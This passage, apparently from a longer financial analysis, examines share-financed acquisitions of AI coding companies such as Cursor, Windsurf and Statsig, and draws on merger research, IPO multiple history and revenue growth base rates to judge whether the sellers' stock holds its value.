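Another reason to use the market price, even if SpaceX's shares are overpriced, is that SpaceX could have sold the same shares to investors for cash. If it could have raised $60 billion that way, it gave up $60 billion by using them to buy Cursor. Overpricing is a good reason to issue shares, but it doesn't justify overpaying for Cursor. If Cursor is worth only $20 billion, SpaceX's owners would have been $40 billion better off if the company had sold the shares and kept the money.

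This argument assumes SpaceX could have sold that many shares at the market price. It had raised $75 billion only two months earlier, and lock-ups on many existing shares were ending. Another sale almost as large might have pushed the price down sharply and raised much less than $60 billion. The cash SpaceX could realistically have raised is the right cost for comparing the takeover with other uses of the shares. Morningstar's lower figure is useful for comparing buying Cursor with issuing no shares at all.

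For Cursor's former owners, the dispute is about how much of their wealth will last. If Morningstar is right, the shares they accepted are worth $24 billion in the long run, and they can get more only by selling before the market price falls. In that case, SpaceX's owners could have made a fair deal even if Cursor never comes close to being worth $60 billion.

### Windsurf

In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy the AI code editor Windsurf for about $3 billion, but its exclusive right to complete the purchase lapsed in July. Google then agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers and engineers. Google bought no shares in Windsurf, and the licence was non-exclusive, so Windsurf could still use and sell its own technology. Three days later, Cognition announced it would buy the rest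 of the company, including its product, brand, customers and most of its staff.

A licence-and-hiring deal is usually faster than a takeover. The buyer can often avoid the merger review that a purchase of this size would require before closing, although regulators may still investigate. The buyer also does not take on most of the startup's contracts and legal liabilities.

These deals can divide the money very differently from a takeover. In a takeover, the buyer pays all the shareholders. A licence fee goes to the startup, whose board decides how much to pass on to shareholders, and the new pay packages go only to the people the buyer hires. According to press reports, about half of Google's $2.4 billion went to Windsurf's investors and the other half to roughly 40 people who moved to Google, with the two founders receiving a large part. For those who moved, that would be an average of about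 $30 million per person.

Employees who stayed at Windsurf were in a much weaker position. A $3 billion sale to OpenAI would have paid someone with 0.1% of the company about $3 million, ignoring liquidation preferences. After the Google deal, many employees risked receiving little or nothing. Cognition then promised every remaining employee a share of the proceeds from its purchase. It also gave them full credit for the shares they had earned so far, including employees who hadn't yet completed the usual minimum period.

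Google's $2.4 billion is therefore a poor guide to Windsurf's value as a business. Google paid to hire a group of people and use some technology, while the revenue went to Cognition, so dividing $2.4 billion by Windsurf's revenue would not give a multiple that any buyer paid.

### Paying with OpenAI's private shares

OpenAI bought two companies with its own private shares in 2025. In May it agreed to buy io, a hardware startup co-founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, at a valuation of about $6.5 billion. OpenAI already owned 23% of io, so it paid roughly $5 billion in shares for the rest. In September it agreed to buy Statsig, whose software lets companies test changes to their products, for $1.1 billion in shares.

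When a private company buys another with its own shares, the two sides have to agree on what both companies are worth. The $1.1 billion price for Statsig was based on OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in its funding round that spring. In October, OpenAI's staff sold shares at a valuation of about $500 billion. At that valuation, and ignoring dilution, the shares OpenAI had agreed to pay for Statsig were worth about $1.8 billion. By the funding round of March 2026, they were worth up to about $2.7 billion.

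OpenAI may therefore have paid much more for Statsig than the announced $1.1 billion, if investors were already willing to value OpenAI at close to $500 billion in September. An announced price can also overstate what sellers receive if they accept ordinary shares at the price of preferred ones.

The sellers of io and Statsig also have fewer ways to get cash than sellers paid in listed shares. Until OpenAI goes public, they depend mainly on its tender offers.

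## Do acquisitions paid in shares hold their value?

Sellers who accept shares are investing in the buyer, so the buyer's reason for not paying cash matters to them. It may simply want to save cash, but economists have concentrated on two other reasons. The buyer may want to share the risk of purchasing a company that is hard to value, which can be fair to both sides. Or its managers may know that its shares are overpriced and want to pay with them while the price is high, which can leave the sellers with much less than they agreed to.

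### Sharing the risk of a bad purchase

The risk-sharing explanation goes back to *A Theory for the Choice of Exchange Medium in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Hansen, 1987). Owners usually know more about their company than a buyer does, and paying them in shares makes them bear part of the loss if the company does worse than expected.

Suppose a buyer called Ash is worth $100 million and wants to buy Oak, which is equally likely to be worth $50 million or $150 million. If Ash pays $100 million in cash and Oak turns out to be worth $50 million, Ash's owners lose $50 million. If Ash instead pays by giving Oak's owners half of the combined company, the same outcome leaves Ash's owners with half of a $150 million company, or $75 million, so they lose only $25 million. But they also give up half of the gain if Oak turns out to be worth $150 million.

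This protection is weak when the buyer is much larger than the company it buys. If Ash were worth $900 million, Oak's owners would get 10% of the combined company, and Ash's owners would still bear $45 million of the $50 million loss. Risk sharing therefore explains little about SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, whose shareholders received only about 3% of SpaceX.

### Spending overpriced shares

Shleifer and Vishny (2003), in *Stock market driven acquisitions*, describe a market in which investors misprice both companies but managers know what each is worth. They assume that merging adds nothing to either business, so one side's long-run gain is the other's loss.

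Rowan and Spruce are two invented companies in such a market. Rowan is really worth $10 billion but has a market value of $30 billion. Spruce is really worth $5 billion. Rowan buys Spruce for 20% more than its market value, entirely in shares, and investors value the merged company at the sum of the two market values. The outcome depends on how overpriced Spruce is.

| | Spruce less overpriced than Rowan | Spruce more overpriced than Rowan |
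|---|---|---|
| Spruce's market value | $7.5 billion | $20 billion |
| Price Rowan pays | $9 billion | $24 billion |
| Market value of the merged company | $37.5 billion | $50 billion |
| Spruce owners' stake | 24% | 48% |
| Real value of that stake | $3.6 billion | $7.2 billion |
| Long-run result for Spruce's owners | $1.4 billion loss | $2.2 billion gain |
| Long-run result for Rowan's owners | $1.4 billion gain | $2.2 billion loss |

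Shleifer and Vishny's general formula gives the same results:

buyer's long-run gain = V × (1 − P ÷ S)

V is the real value of the company bought, P is the price paid divided by V, and S is the merged company's market value divided by its real value. In the middle column, P is 1.8 and S is 2.5, so Rowan's owners gain 28% of $5 billion, or $1.4 billion. They would break even if Rowan paid $12.5 billion, a premium of 67%.

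Rowan's share price is a poor guide to whether the purchase helped its owners. In the middle column, their holding falls from $30 billion to $28.5 billion when the companies announce the deal, then to $11.4 billion when investors later recognise the real values. That is a 62% loss overall, but without the acquisition the holding would have fallen 67%, to $10 billion.

A buyer that pays with overpriced shares also gets no bargain if the company it buys is even more overpriced. This matters for AI startups because sceptics can't push their prices down by selling short.

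### Why would a seller accept?

Spruce's owners lose $1.4 billion in the middle column only if they keep their new shares. If they sell at once, they receive $9 billion for a company with a market value of $7.5 billion, and whoever holds the shares when the price falls bears the loss. Shleifer and Vishny therefore expect sellers to be people who want to cash out, such as founders nearing retirement or managers with options they can't easily sell. The buyer can also win over the target's managers with severance pay, earlier access to their options or senior jobs.

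Patient and honest sellers can make the same mistake. In *Market Valuation and Merger Waves*, by Rhodes-Kropf and Viswanathan (2004), managers accept any offer that appears to be worth more than staying independent. They know the buyer's shares may be overpriced and allow for it, but they can't tell how much of a high offer comes from overpricing and how much from real benefits of combining the businesses.

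Suppose the managers of a company worth $100 million are offered shares priced at $130 million for it. If they believe the shares are overpriced by 10%, they value the offer at about $118 million and accept. But if the shares are actually overpriced by 40%, the offer is worth only about $93 million. When the whole market is overpriced, sellers tend to underestimate how overpriced the offered shares are, so more of them accept.

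Share deals become more common when prices are high. Shleifer and Vishny cite figures showing that all-share deals rose from 32.9% of American acquisitions in the 1980s to 57.8% in the 1990s. That alone doesn't prove mispricing, since a new technology could both raise share prices and give companies good reasons to merge. But industries with many share-financed mergers also do worse afterwards. Meng and Vijh found that from 1989 to 2015, industries with the least share-financed merger activity earned 0.30% a month (almost 4% a year) more than those with the most, after adjusting for risk.

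### AOL and Time Warner

In January 2000 the internet company AOL agreed to buy the media company Time Warner for about $165 billion in shares. *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?* (Savor and Lu, 2009) puts the premium at 48%. AOL's shares fell 17.5% in the three days around the announcement and almost 90% over the next two years. A Time Warner shareholder who exchanged $100 of shares at that premium and kept the AOL shares would have had less than $20 two years later.

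AOL Time Warner wrote down its assets, mostly goodwill, by nearly $100 billion in 2002. AOL had recorded its purchase of Time Warner at the boom-time price of its own shares, so much of the write-down reflected how overpriced those shares had been rather than a decline in Time Warner's film, television and publishing businesses.

AOL's owners did much better than they would have alone. They received 55% of the merged company, although Time Warner supplied most of its revenue. Savor and Lu report that almost everyone now thinks the merger benefited AOL's long-term shareholders, because it turned overpriced shares into a stake in real assets. Shleifer and Vishny interpreted the deal this way in 2000, before it was widely recognised that the merger had failed for Time Warner's owners.

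### Returns after share deals

Buyers that pay in shares have usually done worse on the stock market than buyers that pay cash. Loughran and Vijh (1997), in *Do Long-Term Shareholders Benefit From Corporate Acquisitions?*, followed 947 acquisitions from 1970 to 1989. Over the next five years, companies that completed share-financed mergers earned 25.0% less than comparable companies, while those that bought through cash tender offers, which are made directly to the target's shareholders, earned 61.7% more. Sellers who kept the shares they received had no significant gain overall, even counting the rise in their own company's shares before the takeover.

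The size of this gap is uncertain. Cash tender offers differ from share-financed mergers in more than the method of payment. They are more often hostile, and hostile buyers may be looking for cheap companies. Shleifer and Vishny also mention later work that found smaller, statistically insignificant losses after allowing for mergers clustering in time. When many companies in one industry merge in the same year, a single slump can hurt all of them, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated mergers would.

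In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2005) found that buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion around the announcements of acquisitions from 1998 to 2001. They lost 12 cents for each dollar spent on acquisitions, compared with 1.6 cents in the 1980s. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported that these losses exceeded the gains to the acquired companies' shareholders by $134 billion, so the losses were not just a transfer from buyers to sellers.

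A small number of purchases by companies with extremely high valuations caused the overall loss. Without them, buyers' shareholders would have gained. But a buyer's share price may fall on announcement either because investors think the purchase is a bad one or because the offer has convinced them that the shares were already too expensive. In the second case, the price would have fallen sooner or later even without the purchase.

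### What if the buyer had not made the deal?

Savor and Lu looked for buyers that had wanted to pay in shares but were prevented. They started with American bids from 1978 to 2003 and read news reports to learn why some failed. They kept failures caused by regulators, rival bids or unexpected trouble at the target, and left out those that might have failed because the buyer's shares were overpriced. They mainly compared 1,050 completed share bids with 72 that failed for outside reasons.

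| Time after the bid | Completed share bids | Share bids that failed for outside reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One year | −7.0% | −20.6% |
| Three years | −13.1% | −44.2% |

The percentages are returns relative to companies of similar size and valuation in the same industry. Buyers that completed share bids had poor returns afterwards, but buyers whose share bids failed did far worse. There was no such gap for cash bids, which suggests the benefit of completing a bid came from spending overpriced shares rather than from acquisitions in general.

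The gap could also include real business benefits that the failed buyers missed. To exclude these, Savor and Lu calculated the returns each failed buyer's owners would have earned if the buyer had merged with its target or a similar company and neither business had improved. Their returns would have been up to 11.8 percentage points higher over three years. This is a better estimate of what buyers gain from overpriced shares than the full 31-point gap, but it still rests on a small sample.

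Fu, Lin and Officer (2013) object in *Acquisitions driven by stock overvaluation* that completing a bid may be better than failing but still worse than never bidding. An overpriced company could sell new shares for cash instead. Shleifer and Vishny answer that investors may pay more for shares in a company with an exciting merger than in one that is piling up cash.

Fu and colleagues also point out that many buyers that pay in shares are not overpriced. They estimated each company's real value from its book value, profit and debt, based on how these figures usually relate to share prices in its industry. Of 1,319 share deals completed between 1985 and 2006, 404 had a buyer that was not overpriced or was no more overpriced than its target. They then studied the 425 deals in which the buyer was most overpriced compared with the target.

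These buyers paid an average premium of 39%, compared with 23% in the 404 other deals. Individual companies also paid higher premiums when they were overpriced, about 38% compared with 21% when they were not. In the Rowan example, raising the premium from 20% to 39% cuts Rowan's gain from $1.4 billion to about $0.8 billion. If the merger also made the combined business worth 10% less, Rowan's owners would be worse off.

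Profits at the overpriced buyers fell relative to their assets after the mergers. Fu and colleagues matched each buyer with a similarly overpriced company in its industry that had made no acquisition and issued no new shares. Over five years, the typical buyer trailed the market by 21%, while the typical matched company trailed it by 3%. The five-year gap was not statistically significant under two other methods, although one of them showed a significant gap over two and three years.

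Chief executives may have had personal financial reasons to make these purchases. The typical chief executive of an overpriced buyer received $9.6 million in shares and options from the year before the announcement to the year after completion, compared with $4.9 million at the matched companies.

The matched companies may not have been as similar as they looked. Savor and Lu had avoided such a comparison because, of two companies that look equally overpriced, the one whose managers know its shares are worth less has more reason to bid. It would then do worse even if the purchase helped. *The Benefits of Overvaluation* raises a related objection, that the comparison can't separate the effects of the acquisition, the payment method and the overpricing. Another study, by Ben-David, Drake and Roulstone, used short selling to identify overpriced companies and found that buyers did no worse than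 similar companies that bought nothing, according to Golubov, Petmezas and Travlos (2015), in *Do Stock-Financed Acquisitions Destroy Value?*

The evidence on premiums avoids the matching problem because it compares each company with itself at different times. It is good evidence that managers spend overpriced shares more freely than other money. It is unclear whether the buyer's owners still benefit. Sellers have more reason for concern, because the shares they receive tend to perform poorly under either explanation.

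### Separating the purchase from the share issue

A company's share price usually falls when it sells new shares for cash, because investors suspect that managers are selling while the price is high. A company that pays for an acquisition in shares is also selling new shares, so part of any fall in its share price may have nothing to do with the acquisition. Golubov and colleagues tried to remove that part, using deals and share sales from 1985 to 2009.

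| Event | Average return over five days |
|---|---|
| Acquisition of a listed company for shares | −2.29% |
| Acquisition of a listed company for cash | +0.50% |
| Sale of new shares for cash | −3.16% |

Subtracting the average effect of a share sale (−3.16%) from that of a share-financed acquisition (−2.29%) leaves 0.87%, close to the return on cash deals. These averages mix very different companies, so Golubov and colleagues also estimated how far each buyer's shares would have fallen in an ordinary share sale. They used a statistical model based on the buyer's size, valuation and other traits, and also matched each buyer with similar companies that had sold shares. Most versions of the analysis showed no remaining disadvantage for share deals, though one showed a disadvantage during the boom of 1998 to 2001.

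Investors seem to mark down the buyer's shares because of how it pays, so an announcement loss doesn't necessarily mean they think it has bought the wrong company. But the method measures only what investors believe in the first few days. If they are slow to recognise overpriced shares, as Shleifer and Vishny assume, they may also be slow to recognise a bad acquisition.

Paying cash doesn't guarantee a good purchase either. *Winning by Losing* compares companies that narrowly won bidding contests with the rivals they beat. The two groups' share prices had moved together before the contests, but American winners then trailed losers by 24% over three years. The gap was large in cash-financed mergers, which also left the winners with more debt.

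A cash offer seems to be better evidence of the target's worth than a share offer. Research cited by Golubov and colleagues found that after American bids failed, the share prices of targets offered cash stayed above their pre-bid level, while those of targets offered shares fell back to it. Investors apparently took a cash bid, but not a share bid, as a sign that the company had been undervalued.

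### Private targets and AI companies

Most of this evidence comes from purchases of listed companies, and results for private ones look quite different. Golubov and colleagues also studied 7,128 purchases of private companies and subsidiaries, in which the buyer's shares rose an average of 1.98% over five days. After accounting for other differences, the rise was 0.58 percentage points larger when the buyer paid in shares than in cash.

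One possible reason is that private companies are harder to value, which makes sharing the risk of overpaying more useful. Issuing shares to a few owners also differs from selling them to the public, so Golubov and colleagues compared these deals with private share placements, in which a company sells stock to a small group of investors and its share price often rises. The advantage of paying in shares disappeared in three of four versions of the test.

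Researchers have often assumed that buyers are discouraged from using inflated stock to acquire private companies, because owners who will receive a large block of shares have good reason to examine the buyer carefully. *Are Stock‐for‐Stock Acquirers of Unlisted Targets Really Less Overvalued?* questions that assumption. A rise in the buyer's share price on announcement shows that investors liked the news, but not that the sellers' shares will hold their value for years.

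Averages can also be misleading. NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions* reports that, over 20 years, buyers' shareholders gained from the average purchase of a private company but lost money on such purchases in total, because of big losses during the late-1990s boom. Today's AI deals may be more like those that caused the losses, since the buyers have very high valuations and investors watch them closely. Adra and Barbopoulos found that announcement losses in share deals come mainly from buyers that attract a lot of investor attention.

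Several features of AI deals make the older results hard to apply directly:

- **Size.** Savor and Lu included only targets worth at least 5% of the buyer, and Cursor was well below that.
- **Premiums.** A premium over a startup's last funding round isn't comparable with the 39% that Fu and colleagues measured from daily share prices.
- **Fundamental value.** Estimates based on book value and current profit would class many fast-growing AI companies as overpriced, whether or not their growth later justified the price.
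- **Time to sell.** Resale restrictions make impatience a weaker explanation for accepting shares, although a venture fund may still prefer restricted shares in a listed company to a stake in a startup it can't sell at all.

When the buyer is also private, as OpenAI was when it bought io and Statsig, neither company has daily share prices, so none of these methods can show whether the buyer paid with overpriced shares. The sellers may not find out until a listing or a later share sale.

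## What happened to earlier companies priced this way?

Half of the technology companies that listed in the United States in 2000 ended their first day of trading worth at least 49.5 times their past year's sales. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, reports such multiples for every year since 1980. Ritter is a finance professor at the University of Florida whose records are the standard source on how new listings perform. The returns in the table's last column come from Ritter (2025), *Initial Public Offerings*. They cover listings in every industry and run for three years from the close of the first day.

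| Year of listing | Technology listings | Median price-to-sales ratio, first-day close | Profitable | Average three-year return, all industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 205 | 5.8 | 71% | 29% |
| 1998 | 113 | 11.9 | 36% | 23% |
| 1999 | 370 | 43.0 | 14% | −48% |
| 2000 | 261 | 49.5 | 14% | −60% |
| 2004 | 61 | 7.1 | 44% | 51% |
| 2012 | 40 | 5.0 | 43% | 82% |
| 2018 | 40 | 11.3 | 15% | 79% |
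| 2020 | 48 | 21.8 | 20% | −48% |
| 2021 | 126 | 17.8 | 22% | −49% |
| 2025 | 34 | 13.7 | 24% | |

Technology companies that went public in the four years with the highest multiples later lost about half their value or more on average. Low multiples did not guarantee a gain, however. Companies that listed in 2006, at a median of 6.3 times sales, lost 29% on average as the financial crisis arrived.

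Relative to the market, companies that listed in 2020 and 2021 did worse than those that listed during the internet boom. The 2020 listings trailed the market by 79 percentage points and the 2021 listings by 69, compared with only about 32 for companies that listed in 1999 and 2000. The earlier gap was smaller because most share prices fell between 2000 and 2003, whereas the market rose after 2020.

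Today's AI coding companies are larger than the typical internet company was when it listed. The median technology company that listed in 1999 was four years old and had yearly sales of $12 million, less than a hundredth of Cognition's run rate in December 2026. Among companies that listed from 1980 to 2023, those with at least $100 million of sales (in 2024 dollars) trailed the market by about 3 percentage points over three years, while smaller ones trailed it by 34.

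Large technology companies did better still. Ritter finds that, excluding 1999 and 2000, they beat the market by 14 points, and even the unprofitable ones beat it by 11. This is some of the best historical evidence for the optimists. But it omits the two years when multiples were most like Cognition's, and most of the companies it includes listed at far lower multiples.

### Listings above 40 times sales

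Few large companies have ever listed at more than 40 times sales, and most that did were poor investments. *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*, an analysis of Ritter's data by the investment firm Carson Group, looks at companies with at least $100 million of sales. Those trading above 40 times sales had risen 94% on their first day, then lost 45% over the next three years and trailed the market by 58.5 percentage points. Companies below 5 times sales gained 41% and roughly matched the market.

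Other summaries of Ritter's data give a smaller gap. Currency's *Mind the expectation gap* (2026) counts 14 companies above 40 times sales among 4,110 large listings. Twelve of the 14 trailed the market, and the average shortfall was 15 points. Charles Schwab's *Are Initial Public Offerings (IPOs) Worth It?* (2026), an interview with Ritter, gives the same average shortfall.

The two sets of figures probably start from different prices. Currency seems to use the offer price, which selected investors pay before trading begins, while Carson Group seems to use the first-day closing price. If so, a company offered at 25 times sales whose shares doubled on the first day would be in Carson Group's most expensive group but not in Currency's. Most of the public can buy only after trading starts, so the larger loss is closer to what they experienced. Neither sample is large, and the results of companies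 that listed in the same boom are not independent.

Ritter divides by sales over the past twelve months, not by run-rate revenue, so a fair comparison has to do the same for today's companies. If Cognition's run rate never fell during 2026, its sales over the year to December were at most about $700 million, and its $78 billion valuation was more than 110 times that. If Cursor grew steadily between its published figures, its sales in the year to June were roughly $1.6 billion, and SpaceX paid about 38 times that. SpaceX itself listed at about 96 times sales, according to Currency, a higher multiple than that of any large company in Ritter's data. Cursor's former owners therefore exchanged a company priced near the 40-times threshold for shares priced far above it.

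Dividing by past sales is harsh on fast-growing companies, but many internet companies were also growing very fast in 1999.

### Lock-ups and the end of the internet boom

Internet shares rose more than tenfold between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost the whole gain by the end of 2000. Ofek and Richardson studied about 400 internet companies in *DotCom Mania* to find out why sceptical investors had not kept prices down and what finally changed.

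Their explanation is that investors disagreed widely about what the companies were worth, and the pessimists had trouble acting on their view. Borrowing internet shares to sell them short was unusually expensive. Option prices also suggested that shares to borrow were scarce. Investors can combine options and cash to copy the payoff of a share, and the copy should cost about the same as the share. For internet companies, the share cost more than the copy in 36% of the cases examined, compared with 24% for other companies. A gap like that can last only if the share is hard to sell short.

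Professional investors such as pension funds also owned less of internet companies, holding a median of 26% of the shares, compared with 40% at other companies. When large trades made up little of the first day's trading, which suggests that most buyers were individuals, the median internet listing rose 125%, compared with 27% when large trades were more common.

Lock-ups also kept founders, employees and venture funds from selling. Ofek and Richardson found that shares in 305 internet listings fell 4.1% relative to other internet shares in the five days ending when the lock-up expired, and another 3.3% over the next ten. The number of insiders selling at each company rose from fewer than one a month to about four and stayed near that level for months.

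The slower effect was much larger. Before the crash of March 2000, internet shares' returns relative to the internet index were about 26 percentage points lower in the six months after a lock-up ended than in the six months before. Unusually many lock-ups expired during 2000, and Ofek and Richardson link the crash to the resulting sales.

The timing fits this explanation but doesn't rule out other causes, such as internet companies running short of cash. The lock-up effect disappeared after March 2000. Ofek and Richardson suggest that the optimists had lost confidence by then, so new sellers no longer changed the balance of opinion.

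SpaceX's shares rose 6% in August 2026 on the day of its first large lock-up release. That does not contradict the record of earlier companies, because most of their losses took months. For companies such as Cognition, the limits on selling that Ofek and Richardson describe last as long as the company stays private.

### How revenue can grow while the price falls

A company's share price depends on three things:

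change in share price = change in revenue × change in multiple ÷ change in number of shares

Investors can lose nearly half their money even when a business grows as they hoped. Suppose revenue quadruples, the multiple falls from 50 to 8, and the company issues 15% more shares. The share price is then 4 × (8 ÷ 50) ÷ 1.15, or 0.56, times what it was, a fall of 44%.

Amazon's revenue almost doubled between 1999 and 2001, from $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion, while its share price fell by more than 90%. The shares did not regain their 1999 peak until 2009. Cisco, which makes network equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000, at about 29 times that year's revenue. Its revenue tripled over the next 25 years, but its share price did not pass the old peak until December 2025.

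Snowflake, a cloud database company, is a more recent case. At the close of its first trading day in September 2020, it was worth about $70 billion, or 119 times its revenue for the fiscal year then under way. Revenue has since grown eightfold, to $4.7 billion. Yet investors who bought at the first-day close of about $254 a share were down 40.7% by April 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *If You Bought Snowflake at Its IPO, You’re Still Down 41%* (2026). The few who paid the offer price of $120 had gained only roughly 25% in more than five years.

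Returns on Figma, whose design tool many software teams use, depended heavily on when investors bought. The company listed in July 2025 at $33 a share. Its shares rose to $142.92, then fell to $38.54 by late December (Wolf Street, 2025). At that point, an investor who bought at the offer price was up 17%, while one who bought at the peak had lost 73%.

### GitHub, GitLab, HashiCorp and Docker

Developer-tool companies are the closest comparison for Cursor and Cognition, and several reached similar multiples before the AI boom. The table includes Snowflake and its competitor Databricks, which sell to data engineers as well as programmers. For companies that went public, the multiples are based on revenue for the fiscal year of the listing.

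| Company | Price | Multiple | Revenue afterwards | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | $7.5 billion, takeover in June 2018 | 25 to 38 | $2 billion run rate by July 2024 | none of its own |
| Snowflake | $70 billion, first-day close in September 2020 | 119 | up eightfold by January 2026 | down 41% by April 2026 |
| Databricks | $38 billion, funding round in August 2021 | 63 | up eightfold by late 2025 | valuation up 3.5-fold by December 2025 |
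| GitLab | $15 billion, first-day close in October 2021 | 59 | up 3.6-fold by October 2025 | down 63% by December 2025 |
| HashiCorp | $14 billion, offer price in December 2021 | 44 | up 82% by January 2024 | down 56% at takeover price |

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, is the best precedent for Cursor's sellers. Microsoft bought it entirely with shares, when press reports put GitHub's annualised revenue at $200 million to $300 million. In July 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that figure had reached $2 billion. He added that Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, was already a larger business than all of GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it.

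Microsoft's return on GitHub depends on what the company would sell for now. At 6 times revenue, roughly the multiple of listed cloud-software companies, a $2 billion run rate would make GitHub worth $12 billion. That is a gain of about 8% a year on the purchase price, excluding any cash GitHub earned or used since. At 10 times revenue, the gain would be about 17% a year. At the lower multiple, the price was only reasonable, even though GitHub's revenue grew at least sevenfold in six years.

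GitHub's sellers did much better if they kept their Microsoft shares. Microsoft's share price roughly quadrupled between the closing in October 2018 and July 2024, which would have turned $7.5 billion into about $30 billion. Very little of that gain came from GitHub. Unlike SpaceX, Microsoft was a highly profitable buyer with a market value of about 7 times its yearly revenue.

GitLab, which competes with GitHub, had the more common experience. Its revenue grew from $253 million to about $900 million in four years, but its multiple fell from 59 to about 7 and it issued about 17% more shares:

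3.6 × (7 ÷ 59) ÷ 1.17 = 0.37

HashiCorp, which sells software for managing cloud computers, went public at $80 a share. In April 2024, IBM agreed to buy it for $35 a share in cash. Excluding HashiCorp's cash, the price was $6.4 billion, or 11 times the past year's revenue. That was still a high multiple by ordinary standards, but investors who bought at the offer price and held until the sale lost more than half their money.

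Programmers almost everywhere adopted Docker's tool for packaging software, and investors valued the company at about $1.3 billion in 2017. But it struggled to turn that popularity into sales. In November 2019 it sold the part of its business that served large companies, restructured its ownership and raised $35 million. The smaller company then began requiring more of its users to pay, and in March 2022 investors valued it at $2.1 billion, about 42 times annual recurring revenue. Docker's valuation was higher than in 2017, but such a restructuring usually leaves earlier shareholders with a much smaller stake.

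Databricks is the strongest counterexample. Its revenue grew about as much as Snowflake's, yet its valuation rose to $134 billion while Snowflake's share price fell. Databricks started from a lower multiple and was growing faster at the end. It was also still private, so investors in a funding round set its price, whereas Snowflake traded on a public market where sceptics could sell.

### Companies valued in 2021

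Multiples fell across the software industry after 2021. Jamin Ball's median for listed cloud-software companies dropped from above 15 times the next year's expected revenue to between 5 and 6 times by late 2022. Revenue kept growing at most of these companies, but growth slowed as customers cut their budgets. Interest rates also rose from almost nothing to more than 5%, which reduced the present value of distant cash flows.

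The worst results came from companies that went public by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises money and then looks for a business to buy. Ritter counts 198 such mergers in 2021. By the end of 2023, investors who had bought on the first day of trading had lost an average of 73%, while the market had risen 7%.

Private startups took longer to show losses, because a company with enough cash can avoid setting a new price. According to Carta, about a fifth of the funding rounds on its platform in 2023 were at a lower price than the round before. That figure excludes companies that raised no money.

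Some of the best-known startups of 2021 have since had several new prices.

| Company | Business | 2021 valuation | Later prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe | Payments | $95 billion | $50 billion in 2023, $159 billion in February 2026 |
| Klarna | Consumer credit | $46 billion | $7 billion in 2022, about $15 billion at its 2025 listing |
| Instacart | Grocery delivery | $39 billion | about $10 billion at its 2023 listing |
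| Databricks | Data software | $38 billion | $134 billion in December 2025 |
| Hopin | Online events | $8 billion | sold its main business in 2023 for $15 million up front and up to $50 million in all |

The five valuations totaled about $225 billion in 2021, and the latest prices in the table total about $318 billion. Gains at Stripe and Databricks more than offset large losses at the other three, as venture investors say winners should. But the total gain is less than 10% a year, even before allowing for dilution. The five are also famous cases rather than a random sample, and without Stripe and Databricks, the list would show a loss of more than 70%.

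New listings have the same lopsided pattern. Ritter finds that 59% of the 8,883 companies that listed between 1975 and 2020 lost money for investors who bought at the first-day close and held for three years, and 37% lost more than half their value. Fewer than 2% gained more than 500%, but the winners raised the average return to 24%.

Even a very high three-year return can turn out to be paper wealth. The internet company Yahoo had the best three-year return in Ritter's data for 1980 to 2023. It listed in April 1996, rose 154% on its first day and then gained another 3,590% by April 1999. Yahoo's value peaked in early 2000 and fell by more than 90% in under two years.

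The stocks that gained the most over the long run were mostly not among the most expensive listings. In the Charles Schwab interview, Ritter mentions Google, worth $28 billion after its first day of trading in 2004, and Nvidia, worth $600 million after its first day in 1999. Each was worth more than $4 trillion by August 2026. Google's first-day value was about 19 times its previous year's revenue, and Nvidia's was about 4 times.

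### How often do companies grow this fast?

Cognition's revenue would have to grow 56% a year for ten years to justify its December valuation in the reference case, or about 37% a year under the favourable assumptions. Investors can compare such forecasts with a base rate, which is how often similar companies have grown that fast for that long.

*The Base Rate Book* (2016), by the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin and colleagues, sorts American companies since 1950 by their starting sales and counts how many reached each growth rate over periods of up to ten years. Well under 1% grew faster than 45% a year for ten years. The ten-year figures cover only companies that survived the whole period, so a company's chance at the outset of growing that fast is even lower. Companies that started with higher sales grew more slowly, and their growth rates varied less.

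A few famous companies did reach the required rates.

| Company | Starting revenue | Revenue ten years later | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | $0.4 billion (2013) | $9 billion | 36% |
| Facebook | $0.8 billion (2009) | $71 billion | 57% |
| Google | $1.5 billion (2003) | $60 billion | 45% |
| Tesla | $4.0 billion (2015) | $95 billion | 37% |
| Nvidia | $5.0 billion (year to January 2016) | $216 billion | 46% |
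| *Cognition, required* | $1.4 billion | $123 billion | 56% |
| *Cursor, required* | $4 billion | $90 billion | 37% |

Cursor would have to repeat Tesla's decade of growth almost exactly. Cognition would have to grow faster than Google did from nearly the same starting size. Facebook matched the growth rate Cognition would need, but it started smaller and its product cost very little to provide to each new user. ServiceNow, the only business software company among the five, reached 36% growth from less than a third of Cognition's starting revenue.

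These companies show that such growth is possible, but not that it is likely, because the table includes only companies that succeeded. An investor in 2003 or 2009 would have had many other promising companies to choose from.

There are good reasons to think AI companies belong to a different group. Cognition's run rate grew about 13-fold in the year to May 2026, growth that almost none of Mauboussin's companies achieved. Anthropic's rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in about five months, at a size where companies have usually grown slowly. Customers can start using a coding agent in minutes, and the agent can compete for money that employers now spend on salaries. Nvidia's decade also shows that demand for AI can produce record growth from a base of several billion dollars.

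But fast growth in one year is weak evidence about growth over the next nine. Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok found in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003) that long runs of high profit growth were hardly more common than expected by chance, though sales growth was somewhat more persistent. The base rates also draw on a history that includes computers, mobile phones and the internet, each of which could have been called an exception. A coding company that has to compete with its own suppliers also faces an obstacle that Google and Facebook did not.

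A sensible estimate is therefore well above the base rate for an ordinary company, but how far above is a matter of judgement. If the base rate for growth of 45% or more is below 1%, and Cognition's record makes such growth ten times as likely, the chance is still below 10%.

### Startups funded in hot markets

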